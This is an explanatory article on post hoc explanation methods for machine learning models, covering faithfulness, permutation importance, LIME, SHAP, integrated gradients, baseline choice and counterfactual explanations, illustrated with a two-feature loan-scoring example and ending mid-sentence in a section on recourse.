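# Post Hoc Explanations of Machine Learning Models: What They Can and Cannot Tell Us

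## What is an added explanation layer?

Many machine learning models are too complex for anyone to read. An added explanation layer is a component attached to such a model to report why it made its predictions. Its output may be a list of the inputs that mattered most, a change to the input that would have altered the result, or a few sentences of reasons. The output is a post hoc (Latin for "after this") explanation if the layer works on an already trained model without changing its predictions.

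In machine learning, a model is a rule that turns an input into an output. A learning algorithm produces the rule from a large set of examples, each pairing an input with the correct output, and the model then predicts outputs for new inputs. Each input variable, such as an applicant's income or a word in an email, is called a feature. The prediction is often a score between 0 and 1, and a separate decision rule turns the score into an action. A spam filter, for example, might delete every message that scores above some threshold. Models built this way pick up whatever correlations the examples contain. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, imagines a set of images in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on these images might label every orange object a basketball and still do well on test images from the same source.

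A black box is a model whose calculation people cannot follow. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the function may be too complicated for any human to understand, as with a deep neural network, or its owner may keep it secret, as with COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Publishing the formula would reveal a secret model but would do little to help people follow one that is too complicated.

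*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an early example of why an added explanation layer can be useful. It describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of held-out posts right. Explaining one of its predictions exposed a problem that the accuracy figure did not show. The explanation picked out the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

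### A loan model small enough to check

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on two features. A is 1 if the applicant has a stable income and 0 otherwise; B is 1 if the applicant has no missed payments and 0 otherwise. The score is

score = 0.2 + 0.4A + 0.1B + 0.2AB

and the bank approves the loan at 0.5 or more. There are only four possible applicants:

| Stable income (A) | No missed payments (B) | Score | Decision |
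|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Approve |

The last term of the formula adds 0.2 only when both conditions hold, so the effect of each feature depends on the other. A clean payment record adds 0.1 to the score of an applicant without a stable income and 0.3 to the score of an applicant with one. The bank approves exactly those applicants who have a stable income, so payment history changes the score but never the decision.

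If a lender in the United States refuses the applicant in the first row, who has A = B = 0 and a score of 0.2, it must send a notice listing the "principal reasons". Developers have proposed algorithmic explanation methods for writing these notices when a black box makes the decision (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

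A formula this short doesn't need an explanation layer. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The loan model is useful here because anyone can compare an explanation of it with the formula and see where the explanation is correct and what it leaves out.

### Where an explanation can attach

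Lipton separates two things people mean when they ask for an interpretable model. One is transparency, which answers the question "how does the model work?" A model might be transparent because a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, because each part of it has a plain meaning, or because the training procedure is well understood. The loan model meets the first two criteria. A linear model with thousands of features fails the first, even though it uses only multiplication and addition. The other thing people mean is post hoc explanation, which answers the question "what else can the model tell me?" Lipton compares this to the way people give reasons for their decisions, although nobody can read those decisions off their brains. Lipton adds that people may decide by one process and explain by another.

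A post hoc layer sits outside the model, and the main practical difference among these layers is how much access they have to it. With the least access, a layer can only send inputs and read outputs. That is enough for the loan model, since four queries return the entire table. With thirty yes-or-no features, there would be more than a billion possible applicants, so the layer would have to query a sample and generalise from the outputs. These methods are model-agnostic, meaning they work on any model that can be queried, including one whose inner workings are secret.

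Other layers use the model's internal workings. On the loan model, such a layer would read the numbers 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 directly. On a neural network, it might compute the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes by a tiny amount, or it might study the activations, the lists of numbers that the network produces partway through its calculation. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction between a behavioural level, where researchers change inputs and watch outputs, and an internal level, where they inspect what the network computes along the way. Layers with different levels of access can produce the same kind of explanation. For example, Lundberg and Lee offer one method of estimating their feature scores that only queries the model, and faster methods that use the structure of a particular model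 type.

With either kind of access, the model completes its prediction before the explanation layer runs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) states that, as a result, the explanation is an output of the explanation method, not of the model. If the explanation does not match the model, nothing in the prediction will show it.

The remaining place for an explanation is between the input and the prediction. Suppose the bank's system starts from raw account statements. A neural network reads them and reports only two judgments, A and B, and the formula computes the score from those alone. The pair "no stable income, missed payments" now explains the refusal, and the statements can affect the score only through those two judgments. If a clerk corrects A to 1, the score becomes 0.6 and the bank approves. This arrangement is an explanation bottleneck. *Interpretability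 Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) classes it as intrinsic, meaning that designers constrain the architecture so that it produces the explanation. The paper also warns that designers often constrain only part of the model. The example has that weakness, because the network that decides whether an income is "stable" is as opaque as before.

### One prediction or the whole model

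An explanation can be local, covering a single prediction, or global, covering the whole model. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for reasoning over explanations, treats this distinction as separate from whether a method has access to the model's internals, so any combination of the two is possible.

In the loan example, "a clean payment record would have added 0.1" is a local statement. It is correct for the refused applicant but wrong for an applicant with a stable income, whose score would have risen by 0.3. "The bank approves people with a stable income" is a global statement. It is correct for every decision but does not describe the scores. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare simplified explanations of this sort to scientific models such as Newtonian mechanics, which works well for most engineering but fails at very large and very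 small scales. Engineers know roughly where Newtonian mechanics fails, but the recipient of a local explanation usually isn't told where it stops applying. Mittelstadt and colleagues think such an explanation is at worst misleading when the recipient does not understand its limits.

Researchers worked on global explanations first. In the mid-1990s, Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* derived if-then rules from trained networks, and *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) already had enough such techniques to review. Many of the early methods required a special kind of network or training procedure. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that required neither. It queried the network and built a decision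 tree (a branching series of tests on the features) from the outputs. With at most 15 branching points, the trees gave the same classification as the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases across four data sets, a measure of agreement the paper called fidelity. General-purpose explainers came two decades later. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, explains one prediction of any classifier by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near that input. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, divides a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory, and its framework includes LIME and five other methods as special cases.

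### Faithful, plausible, and true of the world

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, the refused applicant might receive a notice giving "missed payments" as the only reason. The notice is plausible, because the applicant did miss payments and banks do refuse people for that. But it is not faithful, because an applicant who clears the record will score 0.3 and be refused again.

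Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation faithfully describes how a model reached its answer, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions doesn't settle the question either. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked better, and their results would improve, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answer. A similar worry applies to a text generator that learns from explanations written by humans, because its training rewards sounding like a person with reasons.

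Faithfulness is hard to define. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of language models that explain their own answers, says a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. By that standard, "the bank approves people with a stable income" is perfect because it predicts the decisions, but it omits payment history, which affects every score the model calculates. The measures in use also conflict. One checks whether the prediction stays the same when the model sees only the words an explanation selected, and another checks whether the prediction changes when those words are deleted. If a text contains two words that would each be enough alone, an explanation that selects one of them passes the first check and fails the second. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures, and a third based on small changes to the input,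 can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which seems right but leaves open which scale to use.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model, but readers easily mistake it for a description of the world. Lipton recounts a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma, probably because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" would be a faithful explanation of that model, but it would be dangerous to use for triage. Similarly, the 0.4 in the loan formula shows how much weight the bank gives a stable income, not whether people with stable incomes repay more often.

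Which of these a person needs depends on their purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a refused loan applicant, who has to deal with the bank's particular model, and a biologist looking for genes that affect a cancer drug, who doesn't care about any one model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 studies that applied SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% used the explanations as the biologist would, as evidence about relationships in the data. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that better methods won't fix this inference. Accuracy tests compare a model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither checks whether the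 process inside the model matches the one in nature, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as an experiment. Oh and Jin still think a faithful explanation of an accurate model can suggest a hypothesis worth testing.

### Two questions

When an explanation layer sits outside the model, the prediction does not depend on it. If you switch the layer off or replace its output with nonsense, the refused applicant still scores 0.2. A bottleneck is different because the model computes the score from the explanation alone.

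We can also ask whether the explanation could replace the model. If the bank cared only about decisions, the rule "approve anyone with a stable income" could replace the loan model, since it gets all four decisions right. It could not replace the scores, because it treats 0.6 and 0.9 alike. Rudin's case against post hoc explanation starts from this question, because an explanation that matched the model completely would make the black box unnecessary. Whether an explanation could replace the model is a separate question from whether the predictions depend on it. The income rule could make the bank's decisions even though no prediction ever depended on it. The bottleneck's A and B determine every score, but they cannot produce one without the formula.

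## How is feature importance computed?

Many post hoc explanation methods give each feature a number, called an attribution or feature importance, that measures how much the feature contributed to a prediction or, in some methods, to the model's accuracy. To calculate it, a method compares the model's output with the output it would have given without the feature. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the method has to substitute another value. Much of the disagreement between methods comes from which value they substitute.

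### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is a global measure of how much a model's accuracy over a whole data set depends on each feature. *Permutation feature importance*, a documentation page for the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, describes the procedure. An analyst scores the model on a table of data with known outcomes, then shuffles one column, so that each row receives some other row's value for that feature, and scores the model again without retraining it. The analyst repeats the shuffle several times and averages the results.

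importance of a feature = original score − average score after shuffling its column

In the library's example, a linear model predicts an outcome for diabetes patients with an R² (the share of variation the model accounts for) of 0.356. Averaged over thirty shuffles each, shuffling a blood measurement called s5 lowers R² by 0.204, and shuffling body mass index lowers it by 0.176.

The idea goes back to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests, which combine many decision trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a version as the model's expected error with the feature scrambled, divided by its ordinary error. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the error.

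The result depends on how one measures the model's performance. Suppose the bank tests its loan model on past customers, with equal numbers of the four kinds, and each score equals the share of those customers who repaid. If approving a customer who repaid and refusing one who did not both count as correct, the decisions are correct 80%, 70%, 60% and 90% of the time in the four rows of the table, or 75% overall. Shuffling the income column makes approval and refusal equally likely for every customer and cuts accuracy to 50%, so income has an importance of 0.25. Shuffling payment history changes no decision, so its importance is 0. But payment history does matter for the same model if the bank measures squared error on the scores instead. The ordinary error is 0.175, and it rises to 0.305 when income is shuffled and to 0.2 when payment history is, which gives ratios of about 1.74 and 1.14.

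Permutation importance also describes one particular model. According to the scikit-learn documentation, a feature with low importance for a bad model could be very important for a good one. Even two good models may rely on different features, so Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the highest and lowest reliance on a feature among all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as the best. They applied this to COMPAS, the proprietary risk score used in courts, by studying models that imitate it well, and concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score.

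### LIME

The simple model that LIME fits near an input is usually a linear one with few terms. Ribeiro and colleagues begin by describing the input in parts that a person can recognise, whatever the model itself uses. For a text the parts are words, and for an image they are "superpixels", patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Each part can be present (1) or absent (0). The algorithm then runs as follows:

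1. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of its parts removed. Removing a word means deleting it, and removing a superpixel means turning it grey.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Choose at most K parts, using a regression method called Lasso that favours short formulas, and fit a linear model on those parts to the recorded outputs by weighted least squares.

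The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the black box, z is an altered copy, z′ is its list of ones and zeros, and the sum runs over all the copies. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. L therefore measures how badly g imitates f near the input. Ω penalizes complexity so that g stays short enough to read. For text, it is infinite if g uses more than K words.

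The loan model has only four possible inputs, so sampling is unnecessary. Let "removing" a feature mean switching it to its other value, and let each switch cut the weight to a quarter. The refused applicant then has weight 1, the two applicants who differ in one feature have weight 1/4, and the applicant who differs in both has weight 1/16. Weighted least squares gives

g = 0.192 + 0.44A + 0.14B

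With equal weights for all four applicants, the coefficients would be 0.5 and 0.2. As the neighbourhood shrinks, they approach 0.4 and 0.1, the slopes at the refused applicant's position. All of these are correct fits to the same model, and the user may never learn which kernel width produced the coefficients on the screen. The fitted line also predicts 0.192 for the refused applicant instead of the true 0.2.

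Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge other limits. If a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of superpixels can express that, because the tone is not located in any one patch. If the model curves sharply even close to the input, no short linear formula will be faithful, although users can measure how well the formula fits the altered copies. Computing an explanation is fairly quick for small models. With 5,000 copies, explaining a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016, while explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

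### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a game-theory rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are the model's features and the earnings are its prediction.

The computation starts with a value function, v(S), which gives the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. Suppose that A and B are independent across all applicants and that each equals 1 half the time. For the refused applicant, who has A = B = 0, we compute v(S) by holding the known features at 0 and averaging the model's output over the possible values of the unknown ones.

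| Known features | Scores averaged | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A only | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.25 |
| B only | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The explanation has to account for the drop from 0.5, the average score, to 0.2. How much of it belongs to A depends on the order in which the features become known:

- If A comes first, it moves the expected score from 0.5 to 0.25, a change of −0.25. B then moves it from 0.25 to 0.2, a change of −0.05.
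- If B comes first, it moves the expected score from 0.5 to 0.4, a change of −0.1. A then moves it from 0.4 to 0.2, a change of −0.2.

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the orders. For A it is (−0.25 − 0.2)/2 = −0.225, and for B it is (−0.05 − 0.1)/2 = −0.075. They sum to −0.3, which equals 0.2 − 0.5.

For n features, the general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

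The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, each share is one half. The second bracket is the change from adding i to S.

The values add up because Shapley values satisfy completeness, which means the attributions always sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline, here the whole population of applicants. Shapley values also satisfy linearity. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines linearity for models that are sums of separate functions of single features, where each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. In a broader form, the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. We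 can use this form to check the loan result. The terms 0.4A and 0.1B contribute 0.4 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.2 to A and 0.1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.05 to B. The interaction term 0.2AB is 0 for this applicant and averages 0.05 over the population, and the two features share the difference of −0.05 equally, receiving −0.025 each. The totals are again −0.225 for A and −0.075 for B.

Splitting the interaction evenly is a convention, and the two resulting numbers do not show that an interaction exists. The applicant would gain 0.4 by finding steady work, so −0.225 does not measure the effect of that change either. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that completeness and linearity do not guarantee answers to questions about the effects of such changes.

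Lundberg and Lee defend the Shapley formula with a uniqueness theorem. They consider all explanations that, like LIME's, assign each feature a number and add the numbers up. Given a value function, only Shapley values satisfy three requirements:

- The numbers must add up to the model's actual output.
- A missing feature must get zero.
- If a model changes so that a feature contributes as much as before or more, whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall.

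LIME's usual weights do not guarantee the first or third property, and the 0.192 in the loan example violates the first. But the theorem assumes a value function has already been chosen, and there is more than one way to define it.

Exact computation quickly becomes impossible. There are 2ⁿ sets of known features, so thirty features require more than a billion values of v, each of them an average over many model runs. One shortcut is to sample some of the orderings at random. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, instead recovers the Shapley values from a weighted linear regression like LIME's, with a different weight for each set:

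weight = (n − 1) / (number of sets of size k × k × (n − k))

where k is the number of features kept. With thirty features, keeping one gives a weight of 1/30, and keeping fifteen gives less than a billionth. Nearly empty and nearly full sets thus carry most of the information, and a sample can concentrate on them. Keeping none or all of the features gives an infinite weight, which forces the fitted line to match the average prediction and the actual one exactly.

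Other shortcuts use the model's structure. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. For models built from decision trees, the Tree SHAP algorithm quickly computes exact Shapley values under whichever assumption about related features the user selects.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

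Computing Shapley values requires running the model many times, which takes a lot of computation for an image with tens of thousands of pixels. For a neural network, the gradient is a source of information that takes less computation, because software can compute it for all inputs in one pass. If the inputs to the loan formula can be fractions, its gradient is 0.4 + 0.2B for income and 0.1 + 0.2A for payment history. For the refused applicant, these equal 0.4 and 0.1.

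A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to an input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function of one input that equals x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1. Raising x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Trained networks often flatten out in this way, and then the gradient is zero even for inputs that had a large effect on the output.

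Integrated gradients, the method that paper proposes, corrects this by starting from a baseline input b and moving in a straight line to the actual input x, adding up the gradients on the way:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient along the line between them, and the factor in front is the feature's change in value from baseline to input. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the feature's change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the model's output. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough.

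For the refused applicant, we can use the baseline A = B = 0.5, where the loan formula gives 0.5. Along the straight line from this baseline to the applicant's values, A = B = 0, both features average 0.25. The gradient for income (A) therefore averages 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45. Income changes by −0.5, so its attribution is 0.45 × −0.5 = −0.225. The gradient for payment history (B) averages 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.15, and payment history also changes by −0.5, so its attribution is −0.075. These attributions again equal the Shapley values.

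Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). The first number is always the smaller on the straight line between them, so integrated gradients gives it the full credit of 1. Shapley values add the features one at a time and average over both orders. In either order, the output stays at 0 after the first feature is added and rises to 1 after the second, so each feature gets a half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

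Integrated gradients also has a uniqueness theorem. Like Shapley values, it is complete and linear, and it gives zero to any input the function does not depend on. It also gives identical results for any two networks that compute the same function, which some earlier methods for neural networks do not. The only methods with all these properties accumulate gradients along a path or average over several paths. Integrated gradients uses a straight line, the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. The theorem does not rule out Shapley values, because they average over many paths, each of which changes one feature at a time. Each method is therefore the only one that meets its own list of requirements, and a user who sees only one of the theorems may think the choice of method is more settled than it is.

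### The baseline

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that researchers should report them alongside the results. One of the most consequential is the baseline. Here are the refused applicant's Shapley values against four different ones, with the features varied independently:

| Baseline | Its average score | Stable income | Payment history | Sum |
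|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.5 | −0.225 | −0.075 | −0.3 |
| Approved applicants | 0.75 | −0.45 | −0.1 | −0.55 |
| The ideal applicant (A = B = 1) | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| All zeros | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is a correct calculation. Income counts for three times as much as payment history when the refused applicant is compared with all applicants, and four and a half times as much when the comparison is with approved ones. Comparing with approved applicants arguably fits a refusal notice best, because the refused applicant wants to know why others got the loan, but the bank has to choose the comparison, because the attribution method doesn't determine it. The last row looks absurd because the refused applicant is identical to the all-zero input, so there is no difference to explain.

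A baseline of zeros is nevertheless common. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) runs integrated gradients in 50 steps from zero in its benchmark of several methods. For images, zero usually means black. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend black for object recognition, arguing that the network's output for a black image is close to neutral, so the attributions can be read as shares of the score. But a black pixel then gets an attribution of zero, even if the object is black, because the factor (xᵢ − bᵢ) in their formula is zero. Sarpong and Commey list several alternatives, including the population average, samples of training data and a blurred copy of the image.

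The choice of output scale is also easy to miss. According to its current documentation, SHAP's tree explainer explains a model's raw output by default. For a yes-or-no classifier built with XGBoost, a popular tree library, that output is the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no"). The attributions then add up to a log-odds value, not to the probability the user sees.

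### Related features: true to the model or true to the data?

So far A and B have been independent. In real data, people with stable incomes probably miss fewer payments, so the analyst must choose whether the replacement values should reflect that relationship. The interventional, or marginal, approach ignores it by fixing the known features and drawing the rest from the whole population. The conditional approach draws the rest only from people who share the known values.

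In the extreme case, half of all applicants have both qualities and half have neither. The average score is then 0.55, and the refused applicant scores 0.35 below it. The table shows how each approach divides this difference. It also covers the rule "approve anyone with a stable income", with approval counted as 1 and refusal as 0.

| Model | Approach | Stable income | Payment history |
|---|---|---|---|
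| Loan score | Interventional | −0.25 | −0.1 |
| Loan score | Conditional | −0.175 | −0.175 |
| Income rule | Interventional | −0.5 | 0 |
| Income rule | Conditional | −0.25 | −0.25 |

In the conditional rows, the two features get equal credit because knowing either one reveals the other. For the income rule, this means half the credit goes to a feature the rule never uses. The interventional rows avoid this problem, but computing them requires running the model on applicants who don't exist in this population: those with a stable income and missed payments, or with an unstable income and no missed payments.

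Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional approach using an example equivalent to the income rule. They distinguish a person's actual features from the numbers entered into the program. A person's income and payment history may influence each other in ways nobody has worked out, but the inputs alone determine the program's output, and one can change an input without changing the others. If the aim is to explain the program, they argue, one should change inputs in this way. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used interventional ones only as an approximation, assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues conclude that SHAP should have been defined with interventional averages, and that researchers who tried to improve it with better conditional estimates were making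 it worse.

The case against interventional attributions is that they rely on unrealistic inputs. Training gives a model no reason to behave sensibly on combinations that never occur, so part of an attribution may reflect behaviour that no real person will ever encounter. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) adds that such inputs can inflate the apparent importance of correlated features. Permutation importance has the same problem, because shuffling a column also creates impossible rows. But the scikit-learn documentation describes the opposite error for this method. When two features carry the same information, the model can still use one after the other is shuffled, so both look unimportant. In its example, which uses breast cancer data, no feature appears to matter. Permutation importance can therefore be too low if the model spreads its reliance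 over related features, or too high if it reacts strongly to combinations it has never seen.

Supporters of conditional values also argue that crediting an unused feature is not always a mistake. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which mainly uses the conditional approach, quotes a description of it as measuring how much the model depends on the information a feature carries, rather than the feature's place in the formula. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional values gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model, because it is correlated with features that were. The researchers point out that the same effect could reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a protected characteristic its developers removed, although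 checking the correlations would also work.

Chen and colleagues call the interventional approach "true to the model" and the conditional approach "true to the data". They recommend the first for the refused loan applicant and the second for the biologist. To test the first recommendation, they trained a model to predict loan default and let each applicant reset up to ten features to the average, in the order that the attributions ranked them. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more. This result is weaker than it looks, because for a linear model an interventional value is exactly the change that resetting the feature would produce. To test the second, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 at every point down the list. The model had been trained to use few genes,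 so it tended to use only one from a correlated group, and the conditional values spread the credit back over the group. A training method that spreads weight across correlated genes can have much the same effect without conditional attributions.

The interventional approach seems the better default for someone who wants to know what a particular model does with its inputs, provided they check how unrealistic the substituted inputs are. Conditional values also require estimating how every set of features depends on every other, and each way of doing so brings its own assumptions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) also describes a cruder form of removal, which draws every absent feature separately and so breaks even the relationships among the absent features. It produces more unrealistic inputs, yet the analysts in that study rated its explanations the clearest.

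Software defaults often determine the choice. By default, SHAP's tree explainer computes interventional values if the user supplies a background data set, for which the documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 rows. Otherwise, it follows the branches of the trees and weights them by the number of training examples that went down each. Two analysts could therefore use the same function to explain the same prediction of the same model and get different numbers, only because one of them supplied background data.

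### Which methods people use

*XAI-Arena* (2026) lists SHAP, LIME and permutation importance among the methods commonly used in practice. It also lists partial dependence plots, which show how a model's predictions change with one feature, and DiCE, which generates counterfactual explanations. SHAP appears to be the most popular. Of the 15 language-processing experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight had used SHAP, seven LIME and six a gradient-based method such as integrated gradients. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found SHAP in 17 studies. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to mark regions of an image, was second with seven.

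Finance shows a similar pattern. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 81% of the respondents that used AI employed some explanation method, according to a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*. General feature-importance rankings and Shapley values were the most popular. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes the interventional way of computing Shapley values as widely used. An analyst can compute conditional values with software such as the R package shapr, but usually has to select them explicitly.

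## How are counterfactual explanations computed?

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, usually close to the original, for which the model gives a different result. A refused applicant may care more about what would have led to an approval than about how the score came about, which is what an attribution shows. Most later methods build on the formulation by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. Their example is a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have received it on £45,000. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time.

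For the refused applicant in the loan example, we can try every change by hand. A stable income (A = 1) raises the score from 0.2 to 0.6 and brings approval, while a clean payment record (B = 1) raises it only to 0.3. The counterfactual explanation is therefore "with a stable income, you would have got the loan", which leaves out payment history. Yet payment history had a Shapley value of −0.075 when we compared this applicant with all applicants. Both results are correct, because the Shapley value divides up the score, which payment history affects, while the counterfactual concerns the decision, which payment history cannot change by itself.

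### The search

Trying every change works for two yes-or-no features but not for dozens of features that can take any value. Wachter and colleagues adapt the procedure that trains a model. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the model's weights until the outputs fit. To find a counterfactual, they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input, looking for the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

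Here x is the original input, f is the model, y′ is the desired output and d measures distance. The squared term is large when f(x′) is far from y′, and the distance term is large when x′ is far from x. A larger λ allows more distance from x in exchange for an output closer to y′. The search finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

In the loan example, let each switched feature add 1 to the distance, and let the desired output be 0.5, the bank's threshold.

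| Change | Score | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.09λ |
| Stable income | 0.6 | 0.01λ + 1 |
| No missed payments | 0.3 | 0.04λ + 1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.16λ + 2 |

When λ is below 12.5, leaving the applicant unchanged gives the lowest value, and when it is above 12.5, changing income does. Neither of the other two changes gives the lowest value for any λ.

For neural networks, Wachter and colleagues ran the search with ADAM, a standard gradient-based training algorithm. Because the search can get stuck at an input that is better than its immediate neighbours but not the best overall, they started it from several random points and kept the best result. Whoever runs this search needs the model's gradients, although the recipient of the explanation needs no access to the model.

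The choice of distance has a large effect on the answer. Features come in different units, so a raw distance treats a change of one dollar in income like a change of one year in age. Wachter and colleagues divide each feature's change by its typical spread:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance between people's values and the feature's median. Scaling by MADₖ lets a feature that varies widely between people change more for the same penalty, and a few extreme values hardly affect the scale. The formula adds up absolute changes rather than squared ones because squaring penalizes many small changes less than one large change. Absolute distances tend to leave most features unchanged, which gives a shorter explanation.

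They demonstrated this on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average (GPA), entrance exam score (LSAT) and race. The search looked for inputs that would bring each student to an average prediction. One student with a below-average prediction had a GPA of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3:

| Distance | GPA needed | LSAT needed |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
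| Squared changes, scaled by spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

GPAs span a much smaller range than exam scores, so without scaling, the search tended to change the GPA and gave it a value no student could have. With the last distance, only the exam score changed.

Race caused a different problem. The data coded it as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues reran the search with race fixed at each permitted value and kept the counterfactual closer to the student's original data. For both Black students in their sample, the counterfactual changed the student's race to white, which shows that these predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that left race unchanged would not show that a prediction was independent of race, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the features a prediction depends on.

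### Adding requirements

"Be white" is useful evidence for someone auditing the model and useless as advice. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features that the person can act on. They look for the action a that solves

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

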